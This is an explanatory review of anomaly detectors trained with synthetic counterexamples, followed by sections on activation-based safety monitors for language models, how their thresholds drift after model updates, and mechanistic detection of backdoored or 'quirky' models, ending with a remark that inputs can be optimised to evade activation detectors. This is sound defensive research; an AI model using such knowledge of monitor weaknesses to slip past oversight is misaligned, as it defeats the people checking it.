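A detector can also learn from examples of anomalies. Real examples are usually scarce, so researchers make synthetic ones, run them through a network alongside normal inputs, and train a second network to tell the two sets of activations apart. The studies below use synthetic samples only for training and test the detectors on real anomalies, such as unfamiliar handwriting, attacks on computer networks and payment fraud. The results therefore don't show how well the approach would detect generated images or text.

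### Three networks

Sperl, Schulze and Böttinger (2020), in *A³*, introduced a method they call Activation Anomaly Analysis. It combines three networks:

- **The target network** has already learned another task, such as classifying digits or compressing and rebuilding its input. Its weights stay fixed, and its training data counts as normal.
- **The anomaly network** makes counterexamples. In most of the experiments, it is just a random number generator.
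- **The alarm network** receives the activations of all the target's hidden layers and outputs a number from 0 (normal) to 1 (anomalous).

Only the alarm network learns at this stage. For a training input x with label y, and a counterexample x̄, its loss is

loss = CE(y, a(x)) + λ CE(1, a(x̄)),

where a is the alarm network's output and λ is 1. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. If the alarm network outputs 0.1 for a normal image and 0.6 for a noise image, the loss is −ln 0.9 − ln 0.6, or about 0.62. Training reduces it by pushing the first output towards 0 and the second towards 1.

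The noise is crude. Real inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, but each value in a noise sample comes from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so about 62% of the values fall outside the 0 to 1 range.

In the main experiments, which used handwritten characters, network traffic and credit card transactions, the alarm network also trained on up to 100 real anomalies. With 100, AUROC was 88–100% on tests where all the anomalies were of kinds included in training.

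### Anomaly types missing from training

Sperl and colleagues also tested new types of anomaly, but mixed them with the types used in training. In one experiment, the digits 0 to 5 were normal, the training anomalies were 6s and 7s, and the test anomalies were 6s, 7s, 8s and 9s. AUROC was 88%, compared with 99% when the only test anomalies were 6s and 7s.

AUROC is an average over anomalies, so the result for the new digits alone can be estimated from these two figures. If the four digits are equally common, an average of 88% with 99% on the familiar anomalies implies 77% on the new ones. The table gives the same estimate for all four handwriting experiments of this kind, and its last column shows the result of the best competing detector that uses no labelled anomalies. The estimates could be off by a point or two because the published figures are rounded.

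| Normal | Anomalies in training | New anomalies | AUROC, trained types | AUROC, new types | Best competitor, new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 6, 7 | 8, 9 | 99% | 77% | 75% |
| 4–9 | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | 100% | 84% | 86% |
| All digits | A–E | V–Z | 99% | 93% | 97% |
| All digits | V–Z | A–E | 99% | 91% | 94% |

On new types of anomaly, the method performs about as well as detectors that never use a labelled anomaly, or slightly worse. The comparison slightly favours those detectors, because the best one was chosen after the results were known. But in the first two rows, the best one is the reconstruction error of the autoencoder that serves as the target network. Most of the method's advantage seems to come from the 100 real examples, and it mainly helps with anomalies like those examples.

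Results on network traffic were similar. When the test included new kinds of attack, the detector's AUROC on one dataset was 92%, compared with 94% for isolation forest, an older method that measures how easily random splits separate a point from the rest.

We can't tell from these experiments how much the noise contributes, because the alarm network was always trained on real anomalies too. In a smaller experiment, Sperl and colleagues removed the real anomalies and replaced the noise generator with a variational autoencoder, a network that encodes an image as a short list of numbers. Adding large random errors to this list and then decoding it produces improbable variations on normal images. AUROC was 98% on 6s and 7s when the normal digits were 0 to 5, but only 67% on 0s and 1s when the normal digits were 4 to 9.

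### Counterexamples close to normal data

In *Double-Adversarial Activation Anomaly Detection*, Schulze, Sperl and Böttinger (2021) redesigned the method to work without real anomalies. They argue that a detector learns little about where the boundary lies from counterexamples far from normal data, but learns to flag normal inputs if the counterexamples are too close.

DA3D uses an adversarial autoencoder as the target. Its encoder compresses each input into a short code, and training makes the codes of normal inputs roughly follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. A generator network produces new codes, which go through the decoder, and the alarm network takes the decoder's activations as input.

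The generator is trained to produce codes that the alarm network currently classifies as normal and that score well with a third network, the critic. The critic penalises codes that resemble the training data or earlier proposals, and it keeps the codes within a somewhat wider distribution than the normal ones. As the alarm network learns to reject one group of codes, the generator has to produce others that still pass as normal.

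The table compares DA3D with two versions of the original method trained without real anomalies. One uses noise instead, and the other uses samples decoded from random codes drawn from the wider distribution. DAGMM, which combines an autoencoder with a statistical model of its codes, uses no synthetic anomalies. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Data | DA3D | Noise | Random codes | DAGMM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
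| Forest types | 73 | 35 | 53 | 73 |
| Card fraud | 84 | 80 | 42 | 87 |
| Encrypted web lookups | 83 | 73 | 40 | 67 |
| Network attacks | 96 | 78 | 37 | 89 |
| Web addresses | 84 | 72 | 68 | 79 |
| Average | 84 | 68 | 48 | 79 |

Noise alone works moderately well on four datasets but fails on the forest data, where the detector tends to rank real anomalies as more normal than normal inputs. Random codes do even worse on average, probably because many of them look normal. If a code had only one number, about 95% of normal codes would lie between −2 and 2, but so would 68% of codes from a distribution twice as wide. The detector would therefore learn to flag many normal inputs.

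The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the counterexamples' quality, though, because the version with random codes received only 500 of them, while DA3D's generator kept making new ones throughout training. DA3D's lead over DAGMM also nearly disappeared (82% against 81%) when 1% of the supposedly normal training data was anomalous, as it may well be in practice.

### What noise can teach

Noise doesn't have to resemble real anomalies to be useful. Zhou, Lau and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks*, show that a classifier trained to separate normal data from noise is really estimating where normal data is common. Let h(x) be the density of normal inputs at x divided by the density of uniform noise there. If a share s of the training examples is normal, the ideal classifier gives x a probability of being normal equal to

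η(x) = s h(x) / (s h(x) + 1 − s).

With equal numbers of normal and noise samples, the probability that an input is normal is 80% where normal data is four times as dense as noise, and 20% where it is a quarter as dense. The boundary lies where the two are equally dense. Training on a larger share of noise moves the boundary inwards. If the share of normal samples, s, is 0.2, an input counts as normal only where normal data is more than four times as dense as noise. The classifier flags every input outside the boundary, whatever kind of anomaly it is.

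Zhou and colleagues prove that a suitable neural network will find this boundary if it has enough data. They assume that every feature has a known range, that the density of normal inputs changes smoothly, and that few inputs lie where the two labels are almost equally likely. They also assume that training finds the best network of a given size. Using the boundary for anomaly detection requires one more assumption, that anomalies occur where normal inputs are rare. This assumption fails for a fraudulent payment with entirely ordinary features.

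Leaving out logarithmic factors, the classifier's error above the lowest possible error shrinks at least as fast as

(1/n*)^(α(q + 1)/(d + α(q + 2))).

Here n* is the number of normal samples or synthetic anomalies, whichever is smaller, and d is the number of features. A larger α means a smoother density, and a larger q means fewer borderline inputs.

The amount of data needed to halve the bound grows exponentially with the number of features, d. If α and q are both 1, the exponent is 2/(d + 3). Halving the bound then takes about 5.7 times as much data with two features, and about 2 × 10¹⁸ times as much with the 119 features in one of the paper's network-traffic datasets. No other method could guarantee a substantially better rate under the same assumptions. The theory explains why training with noise can work, but it doesn't guarantee good detection with any realistic amount of high-dimensional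 data.

### When the boundary is too loose

Random noise should fail as a source of synthetic anomalies when it rarely falls near normal data. Suppose normal inputs occupy the middle half of the range of each of 119 independent features. A uniformly random sample has a 1 in 2¹¹⁹ chance of falling inside that region, and most samples are far outside it. Many boundaries then separate the training data perfectly, including some so loose that a subtle attack would fall inside them and be classified as normal.

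Zhou and colleagues found a similar problem on NSL-KDD, a standard dataset of network traffic. Accuracy fell for two of the four attack types as they added training data. The classifier rejected noise very confidently but accepted many real attacks. They suggest that the classifier had learned to recognize realistic data, which includes real attacks.

The proposed remedy is to raise the threshold until the detector flags 5% of held-out normal inputs, which requires no anomalies. This helps if the original threshold misses attacks that score as less normal than most normal traffic, but it can't help with attacks that score as more normal than ordinary traffic.

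They evaluate the detector by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Random guessing gives an AUPR equal to the share of anomalies in the test data. AUPR doesn't depend on the threshold, so the new threshold can't have raised it. The table gives AUPR in percent for the detector trained on synthetic anomalies and for two detectors trained without them. One of these two, Deep SVDD, learns to map normal inputs close to a central point.

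| Attack | Guessing | Synthetic anomalies | Isolation forest | Deep SVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 43.1 | 90.7 | 94.2 | 86.0 |
| Probing | 19.7 | 93.7 | 92.3 | 84.8 |
| Remote access | 21.8 | 38.9 | 39.8 | 51.5 |
| Privilege escalation | 0.7 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 1.9 |

The detector trained on synthetic anomalies was competitive here but had no clear advantage. It did better on some attacks in a second dataset, Kitsune. One was fuzzing, in which an attacker sends malformed data to find weaknesses. The detector's AUPR on fuzzing was 58%, while the other detectors were close to or below the 35% expected from guessing.

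The theory is only a loose guide to these results. A 27-layer network of the kind it describes did no better than guessing because the training signal vanished across its layers, so the experiments used a much shallower one. According to the theory, training should also use at least as many synthetic anomalies as normal samples. Equal numbers did work well, but using 30 times as many lowered AUPR for probing attacks from 93.7% to 73.3%. The theory predicts that the extra samples will bring little benefit, but not that they will do harm.

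### Adding synthetic anomalies to real ones

If some real anomalies are available, using them as the only anomalies in training can create blind spots. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou et al., 2025) gives the example of a detector trained on healthy patients and patients with high blood pressure. A patient with dangerously low blood pressure resembles neither group, but may differ from the high-blood-pressure patients even more than healthy patients do, so the detector classifies that patient as healthy.

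Suppose that at this low blood pressure, the density of healthy patients is 0.1 and the density of known anomalous patients is 0.001. The healthy density is 100 times as high, so the detector accepts the new patient. If uniform noise with a density of 1 makes up half of the anomalous examples, the density of those examples rises to about 0.5. That is five times the healthy density, so the detector flags the patient.

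Lau and colleagues tested this with a plain neural network classifier on five datasets. Adding synthetic anomalies improved AUPR for 19 of 24 unknown types of anomaly and 5 of 7 known ones. The table gives some of the results, in percent. The paper is inconsistent about which network attack was in the training data. The table follows the paper's results, which list privilege escalation.

| Anomaly | In training | Guessing | Real anomalies only | Real and synthetic |
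|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | No | 43.1 | 34.5 | 79.3 |
| Probing | No | 19.7 | 18.0 | 64.9 |
| Remote access | No | 21.8 | 54.3 | 60.9 |
| Privilege escalation | Yes | 0.7 | 60.9 | 48.6 |
| Overactive thyroid | No | 2.3 | 56.5 | 81.7 |
| Subnormal thyroid | Yes | 5.3 | 51.2 | 75.1 |

Without synthetic anomalies, the classifier does worse than guessing on denial-of-service and probing attacks, as expected from the blood pressure example. Adding synthetic anomalies largely fixes this, although it seems to weaken detection of the known attack.

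Other designs don't have the same blind spot. A classifier built like an autoencoder reached 93.5% on denial of service and 90.0% on probing without any synthetic anomalies. Adding them raised the first figure to 94.0% but lowered the second to 86.0%. Synthetic anomalies may therefore be most useful for plain classifiers.

For pictures of factory parts and for text, the classifier's inputs were the output activations of frozen networks (DINOv2 for pictures and a BERT model for text). In these cases, the synthetic anomalies were random points in activation space. Many of these points probably match no possible image or sentence, but according to the theory they can still help mark the edge of the normal region.

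### Synthetic anomalies that look different from real ones

Synthetic anomalies can also improve a network's features without defining what the final detector should flag. Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Feature Encoder with Synthetic Anomalies for Weakly Supervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, study graphs, in which points represent things such as users or bank accounts and links represent their connections. They made five types of synthetic anomaly:

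- a point with many extra links;
- a point linked to one with very different features;
- a point with all its links replaced at random;
- a point with the features of a very different point;
- a point with a few features shifted by three to five standard deviations.

A shared encoder turns each data point into a list of activations. Five small output networks, or heads, each learn to detect one type of synthetic anomaly from those activations, and a sixth uses 30 labelled examples to learn to detect real anomalies. The encoder first trains on synthetic anomalies alone, then on all six tasks. The sixth head never trains on synthetic anomalies, so they affect it only through the encoder.

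The table gives AUROC in percent for the same encoder without synthetic anomalies, with one head for all five synthetic types, and with separate heads. The real anomalies include fake reviews, spam and financial fraud.

| Dataset | No synthetic anomalies | One shared head | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 93.7 | 96.2 | 96.9 |
| Yelp | 72.2 | 73.7 | 75.5 |
| Weibo | 94.7 | 95.8 | 96.2 |
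| Questions | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.7 |
| T-Finance | 91.9 | 92.8 | 93.2 |
| Average | 83.1 | 84.8 | 85.5 |

Most of the gain comes from using synthetic anomalies at all. Separate heads add about 0.7 points on average, though their benefit on Questions and T-Finance could be chance, given the variation over 16 runs. Keeping the synthetic tasks throughout training also helps. Using them only in the warm-up gave an average of 83.6%.

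When Zhou and colleagues plotted the encoder's activations in two dimensions, the five types of synthetic anomalies and the real anomalies fell in different regions. Training on the synthetic anomalies still improved detection, so they didn't need to resemble the real ones. They probably made the encoder keep information about links and features that it would otherwise have discarded.

The t-SNE plot is weaker evidence than the scores, because t-SNE preserves which points are close neighbours but can distort the distances between groups. Training with a separate head for each type also pushes the encoder to separate the synthetic types. The detector always trained on some labelled real anomalies (30 in the results above, and between 8 and 120 in a separate test), so the study doesn't show that synthetic anomalies alone would be enough.

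### Negative data in every layer

In these methods, either a separate alarm network or an output head learns from the counterexamples. Geoffrey Hinton's forward-forward algorithm, which he proposed in 2022, instead trains each layer of a network directly on real and "negative" data. A layer's "goodness" is the sum of its squared activations, and training raises it for real inputs and lowers it for negative ones:

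probability that the input is real = 1 / (1 + e^(θ − goodness)).

If a layer's activations are 2, 1 and 0, its goodness is 5. With the threshold θ at 3, the probability is 88%. The network scales the activations to a standard length before passing them on. This prevents the next layer from reusing the previous layer's goodness, so it has to rely on the pattern of activations instead.

Low goodness suggests an unfamiliar input, so a network trained this way can use goodness as an anomaly score. But like a detector trained on noise, it can miss real anomalies if the negative data is easy to recognise, because a layer can respond weakly to that data and still respond strongly to a real anomaly. For handwritten digits, Hinton made harder negative examples by joining large patches of two different digits. The strokes look right up close, so the layers have to learn the overall shape to tell these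 images from real digits.

An image generator could supply counterexamples that are more realistic than noise, but its decoder would leave a trace in each one. Pandey's experiments with autoencoder copies show that a classifier can learn to detect such a trace. An alarm network that relied on it would miss an unfamiliar object in a real photograph. Passing the normal photographs through the same decoder before training would largely remove this shortcut.

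### Detecting anomalies without counterexamples

A simpler alternative uses an existing network's activations without synthetic anomalies. *RangeAD* (Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller, 2026) records the range in which each neuron's activation normally falls, leaving out the most extreme 1% or 0.1% of values at each end. The anomaly score is the number of neurons outside their range. This count includes unusually low activations, which one-sided subset scanning misses, as well as unusually high ones.

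Some neurons will be out of range for any input. With 17,664 neurons and 1% cut from each end, a normal image should have about 353 out-of-range neurons on average. An image is suspicious only if it has clearly more than that.

On 12 tabular datasets, average AUROC was at least 79% for all three network sizes, compared with 76% for the best of 18 other detectors. With an ImageNet classifier and the 1% cut-off, AUROC was 99% for optical illusions and 96% for astronomy images. The image test was fairly easy because these images are very different from ImageNet photographs, and because the normal test images included some that the classifier had trained on.

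Hinkamp and colleagues didn't compare their method with Activation Anomaly Analysis or DA3D. The comparison would be useful because counting out-of-range neurons requires neither an alarm network nor decisions about what the counterexamples should look like. An alarm network could still do better when every neuron is within its normal range but the combination is unusual, if its counterexamples include similar combinations.

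## Checking whether a detector will hold up in use

A detector can do well in a study and still fail in use, often because the study's anomalies differed from its normal inputs in a way unrelated to being anomalous. The table lists five checks in the order it makes sense to run them.

| Check | Failure that it reveals |
|---|---|
| Compare the anomalies with matched real inputs | The detector responds to content, file format or image quality |
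| Leave a generator or type of anomaly out of training and tuning | The detector recognises only the anomalies it was built on |
| Correct for the number of features searched | Some of the chosen features look useful only by chance |
| Compare with a simple detector that uses raw activations or surface statistics | The more complicated features add nothing |
| Fix the threshold in advance, using normal inputs | The scores rank inputs well, but too many alarms are false |

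The check for matched inputs comes first because a detector tested on mismatched real and synthetic inputs can pass most of the other checks. For example, if only the real images are JPEG files, a detector that merely recognises JPEG compression will seem to work on a new generator, its features will remain significant after any statistical correction, and its false alarm rate will be steady.

### Matched real inputs

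A good control group differs from the anomalies only in the property the detector is meant to find. The blurred and compressed photographs in the SUN2012 study were such a group. For text, removing final full stops from both classes would eliminate that difference in punctuation.

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AIGI-26*, took more care than most. They collected 126,600 images from 26 recent generators, paired them with real images on similar topics, and saved everything as JPEG without metadata. However, all the real images came from one web collection, LAION-Aesthetics. The team retrained existing detectors on 5% of the images and tested them on the rest and on a separate benchmark, DailyBench.

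The table gives results for four detectors. LTD uses changes in activations between the intermediate layers of a large image network. UnivFD is a linear classifier on the final output of such a network. CNND is an ordinary convolutional network, and MAFDNet is the researchers' own design. Each cell gives the percentage of real images accepted, then the percentage of generated images caught.

| Detector | AIGI-26, as published | AIGI-26, retrained | DailyBench, retrained |
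|---|---|---|---|
| LTD | 96.3 / 3.7 | 76.4 / 97.8 | 9.9 / 94.0 |
| UnivFD | 54.8 / 50.9 | 77.9 / 79.2 | 14.2 / 91.6 |
| CNND | 96.2 / 9.4 | 83.1 / 86.6 | 48.8 / 83.5 |
| MAFDNet | – | 89.7 / 87.3 | 74.3 / 65.3 |

After retraining, LTD flagged about 90% of the real images in DailyBench as generated. It may have learned what LAION-Aesthetics images look like and treated everything else as generated, though the study didn't test this. A different threshold wouldn't help much, because LTD's average precision on DailyBench was 59.8%, and guessing would give 50%. Matching by topic and file format was evidently not enough, so a test should include real images from several collections.

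### Generators that the detector has not seen

The "as published" column shows how detectors built for older generators perform on new ones. Ding and colleagues tested 15 such detectors, and accuracy ranged from 39% to 55%. Average precision was never above 59.2%, so the scores themselves contained little information about which images were generated.

Retraining on 12,660 images raised LTD's accuracy to 87%. So the new images do differ from the real ones in this benchmark, but not in the ways the published detectors had learned. The retrained figures don't predict how the detectors would do on a generator they weren't trained on, because the training and test images come from the same 26 generators.

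In other cases the scores still rank images well and only the threshold fails. In *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift*, Thakur, Li and Stamp (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of frozen networks, using human art and images from two older diffusion models. They fixed each threshold on validation data. For the test, they had the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 generate images from prompts based on 10,000 other human artworks.

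With CLIP, the share of generated images caught fell from 99.7% to 56.8%, but AUROC fell only from almost 100% to 96.6%. The false alarm rate on human art was 0.2%, which left plenty of room to lower the threshold and probably catch many more generated images. With the much smaller ResNet-18, AUROC fell further, from 98% to 80%. The five detectors' results also varied by style, averaging 76% of generated images caught for ukiyo-e prints but only 34% for images in a realist style.

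*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in 10,866 AI-generated images from 2023 to 2025 that had circulated as online misinformation. The three specialised detectors and three general AI models it tested caught a smaller share of the images each year, while their false alarm rates stayed fairly stable. A team that monitors only false alarms would miss this decline.

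Some detectors transfer to generators they were not trained on. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations*, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) lightly adapted DINOv3 and reached an average AUROC of 97.4% on 14 such generators. They chose the final version of the detector by its AUROC on Chameleon and then tested it on other data, so the test generators did not influence the choice.

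Types of anomaly need the same separation. Activation Anomaly Analysis, for example, did much worse on digits that were missing from its training.

### Searching thousands of features

Suppose a researcher tests 32,768 sparse features for a difference between two sets of texts and accepts every p-value below 0.05. Even if no feature really differs between the sets, about 1,638 will pass by chance. A common remedy is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of accepted features that don't really differ.

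*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tests features against knockoffs, which are artificial copies made without using the labels. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original does, and swapping the two would leave the overall statistics of the features unchanged. If the real feature predicts the labels better than its knockoff, the advantage must therefore come from information that the knockoff lacks.

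The method trains one classifier on the real features and their knockoffs together, then calculates for each feature

W = |weight of the feature| − |weight of its knockoff|.

A useless feature is as likely to get a negative W as a positive one. The number of features at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many useless features have reached t. The method picks the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q,

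where q is the acceptable false discovery rate. If 40 features score at least t and 3 score −t or lower, the ratio is 4/40, which just meets a limit of 10%.

Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 features on Pythia-70M, a very small language model, using 4,096 sentences from positive and negative film reviews. He kept the 512 features with the highest average activation. Of these, 332 had a larger weight than their knockoffs, but only 129 passed at a false discovery rate of 10%. On average, at most about 13 of those 129 should be false discoveries, though the actual number could be higher.

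The test can't establish his conclusion that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, because a feature can also fail when its effect is weak or when another feature already supplies the same information. Under the method, useless features should produce some strongly negative scores by chance, yet he describes features with such scores as misleading.

The guarantee is only approximate because the knockoffs assume that activations roughly follow a normal distribution, while a sparse feature is often zero for most inputs. One of the strongest features in the list was active on only 5% of sentences. Keeping only the 512 most active features also removes most of the rare ones, which an anomaly detector may need.

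Knockoffs protect against coincidental associations but don't correct for bad data. The feature that responded to full stops really was associated with ChatGPT's texts in that dataset, so it could easily have passed. The method also needs labels. Without them, a detector has to rely on the comparison used in subset scanning, which runs the same search on normal inputs.

### A simple detector for comparison

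Ding and colleagues' MAFDNet uses no pretrained network. It applies fixed filters for texture, colour and frequency to the pixels and trains a small network on the results. With about 1 million parameters, it reached 88.5% accuracy on AIGI-26, while the retrained LTD reached 87.1% with 440 million. The comparison comes from MAFDNet's designers, so it may favour their method a little. It still shows that good results from a large network's activations don't prove the activations were necessary.

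Sometimes the more complicated method performs clearly better. On images from 4,803 generators, UnivFD's AUROC was 67%, 22 points below that of the blur-based detector by Huang and colleagues. This gap is decent evidence for using intermediate layers.

For a detector that uses sparse features, the natural comparison is the same scoring rule, or a standard one such as the Mahalanobis distance, applied to the original activations. For text, a classifier trained only on length, punctuation and the last character is also a useful comparison. If it does nearly as well as the detector, the dataset probably needs fixing before anyone interprets the features.

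### False alarms when anomalies are rare

AUROC doesn't depend on how common anomalies are, but the share of alarms that are correct does. If a share π of inputs is anomalous, and the detector catches a share d of anomalies and wrongly flags a share f of normal inputs, then

share of alarms that are correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

On ViT-B/16, SAID catches an average of 73.6% of anomalies when it accepts 95% of normal images. The table shows what a detector with these rates would do with 100,000 inputs.

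| Anomalies | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 7,360 | 4,500 | 62% |
| 1 in 100 | 736 | 4,950 | 13% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 74 | 4,995 | 1.5% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is anomalous, the detector raises about 68 false alarms for each anomaly it catches. That is far too many for blocking inputs automatically, but the detector could still help choose which inputs a person should review, because reviewing the 5% it flags would find nearly three quarters of the anomalies.

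For half the alarms to be correct at that rate, the detector could flag only about 1 in 1,360 normal inputs, even if it still caught 73.6% of anomalies. In practice, the stricter threshold would catch fewer anomalies. Setting that threshold takes many thousands of normal inputs, because a sample of 1,000 would contain, on average, fewer than one that scores above it.

The threshold should be set using normal inputs held out from training, and it should stay fixed during the test. If it is chosen afterwards using the test anomalies, the results are unlikely to hold on new data.

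### When the monitored network changes

Even a well-chosen threshold can become wrong when developers update the network. In the example of ten scores used to introduce AUROC, the detector accepted scores up to 7. If an update adds 4 to every score, the five normal inputs score 5, 6, 7, 8 and 11. AUROC stays at 92%, but the detector now flags two of the five normal inputs instead of none.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested linear classifiers that flag harmful prompts from a language model's activations. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the model with an updated version. Across 18 comparisons covering 16 public updates, the false alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.6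 percentage points, so a routine check of AUROC would have missed the problem.

Other updates also damage the ranking. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of two language models, for tasks such as spotting harmful prompts or personal information. Quantization, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 5 points or more in only 1–3% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Classifiers for personal information were the most fragile, with large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for those that distinguished safe requests from unsafe ones that look similar. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found little damage from quantization alone, but a loss of roughly 8–10 points after fine-tuning Qwen2.5-3B to refuse harmful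 requests.

The information usually remains in the activations, but in a different direction. Duan recorded the same unlabelled inputs before and after the update and used them to map the new activations back onto the old ones. In a targeted test, this repaired all 111 damaged classifiers, counting a classifier as repaired if it regained at least half its lost AUROC or got back above 70%. The mapping doesn't necessarily correct the threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, one version left the false alarm rate off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case.

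The simpler remedy, which worked better for false alarms, was to run the harmless prompts that had set the original threshold through the updated model and set the threshold again. This brought the average false alarm rate to within 4% of its target in the nine cases of the first set.

These classifiers learned from labelled prompts, so the exact figures may not apply to anomaly detectors. But a detector with a stored reference set has the same weakness, because its stored activations came from the network before it was updated. Its developers should keep the reference inputs as well as the activations, so they can record new activations after each update. If the detector uses an SAE, they should also check that the SAE's reconstruction error hasn't risen.

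### An unusual input or an unusual computation

A network can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that labels a picture "airplane". The classifier may have recognised an aeroplane, or it may have responded to a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to associate with that label. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to distinguish these cases when the output is the same.

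To study this problem, the research organisation EleutherAI fine-tuned "quirky" language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice, but to use an unreliable rule when it mentioned Bob. The rule is sometimes right, so the answer doesn't always reveal which method the model used. In the original version, a simple detector reached an average AUROC of 95%, but it could have succeeded just by recognising the names.

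Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made detection harder by using 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. The test used hard questions with 24 other names, 12 of each kind. Detection got worse on most tasks, which suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the names.

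The researchers tried several kinds of measurement:

- **Activations** come from each of the model's layers.
- **Attribution** estimates how far the model's choice between "yes" and "no" would shift if the output of one of its attention heads were replaced, for example by its average. Attention heads are the parts that move information between tokens.
- **Probe shift** estimates how such a replacement would affect a small classifier trained to predict the model's answer.
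- **Sparse features** come from a Top-k SAE trained on the model before fine-tuning.

They scored most of these with the Mahalanobis distance or the local outlier factor, which measures how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. The table gives average AUROC over the tasks, in percent. A dash marks a combination with no published result. The detector in the last row also used the unlabelled test questions, so it would suit a search through stored records but not a live alarm.

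| Measurement | Score | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | Local outlier factor | 84.6 | 76.2 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis distance | 81.6 | 74.1 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 85.0 | 73.0 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis distance | 82.7 | 63.9 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 85.2 | 73.7 |
| Sparse features | Number never active on normal examples | – | 73.7 |
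| Activations | Quantum entropy, with unlabelled test data | 93.6 | 79.1 |

Counting sparse features that had never been active before did no better than the Mahalanobis distance on the original activations. The two detectors' results correlated at 0.99 across tasks and layers, so they were probably detecting the same difference. Two other methods did worse on Mistral. A classifier trained to recognise misconceptions reached 64%, and checking whether the model changed its answer when the question was reworded reached 51%.

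The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table gives AUROC in percent, first averaged over detectors and then for the best one.

| Task | Mistral, average / best | Llama, average / best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86 / 100 | 93 / 100 |
| Subtraction | 92 / 100 | 90 / 100 |
| Multiplication | 89 / 100 | 92 / 100 |
| Modular addition | 88 / 100 | 89 / 100 |
| Squaring | 96 / 98 | 97 / 100 |
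| City populations | 91 / 99 | 49 / 58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 80 / 95 | 52 / 58 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 74 / 96 | 53 / 56 |
| Sentiment | 49 / 76 | 53 / 74 |
| Science questions | 52 / 64 | 42 / 57 |

The detectors worked well on arithmetic for both models. On Llama, they mostly failed on the other tasks. This was partly because Llama hadn't learned to behave differently on three of them (hemispheres, inference between sentences and science questions), so there was hardly any unusual computation to find. But Llama had learned the quirk for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly on those.

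The science questions had a separate problem. The correct answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy questions and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so the normal test questions were very unlike the normal training questions. A detector would tend to flag those normal test questions too.

Attribution was most useful on inference between sentences. In EleutherAI's research update on Mistral, the Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 57% on this task, while attribution with the local outlier factor reached 93%. This suggests that measuring a component's effect on the answer can reveal something its activation doesn't. However, combining the two kinds of measurement didn't significantly improve results overall.

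The successful detectors probably didn't all find an unusual computation. Mistral barely learned the quirk for modular addition, yet the best detector was almost perfect there. It had probably detected that the name was Bob-like, which is a property of the input. With the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, AUROC was 84% on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer and 81% on the rest, so the detector wasn't simply recognising wrong answers. It could still have been recognising either Bob's method or Bob's name.

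A useful control would be to run the same prompts through each model as it was before fine-tuning. That model has no quirk, so anything the detector finds there must come from the prompts.

Keenan and colleagues detect anomalies without using activations. They make many small random changes to a model's weights and record how its loss changes on the test input and on a set of trusted inputs. If the model handles the test input in the same way as the trusted ones, the losses should rise and fall together, so a weak correlation suggests a different mechanism. On language models with several kinds of planted trigger, AUROC was at least 98%. One reason they give for this approach is that inputs can be optimised to evade an activation-based detector.
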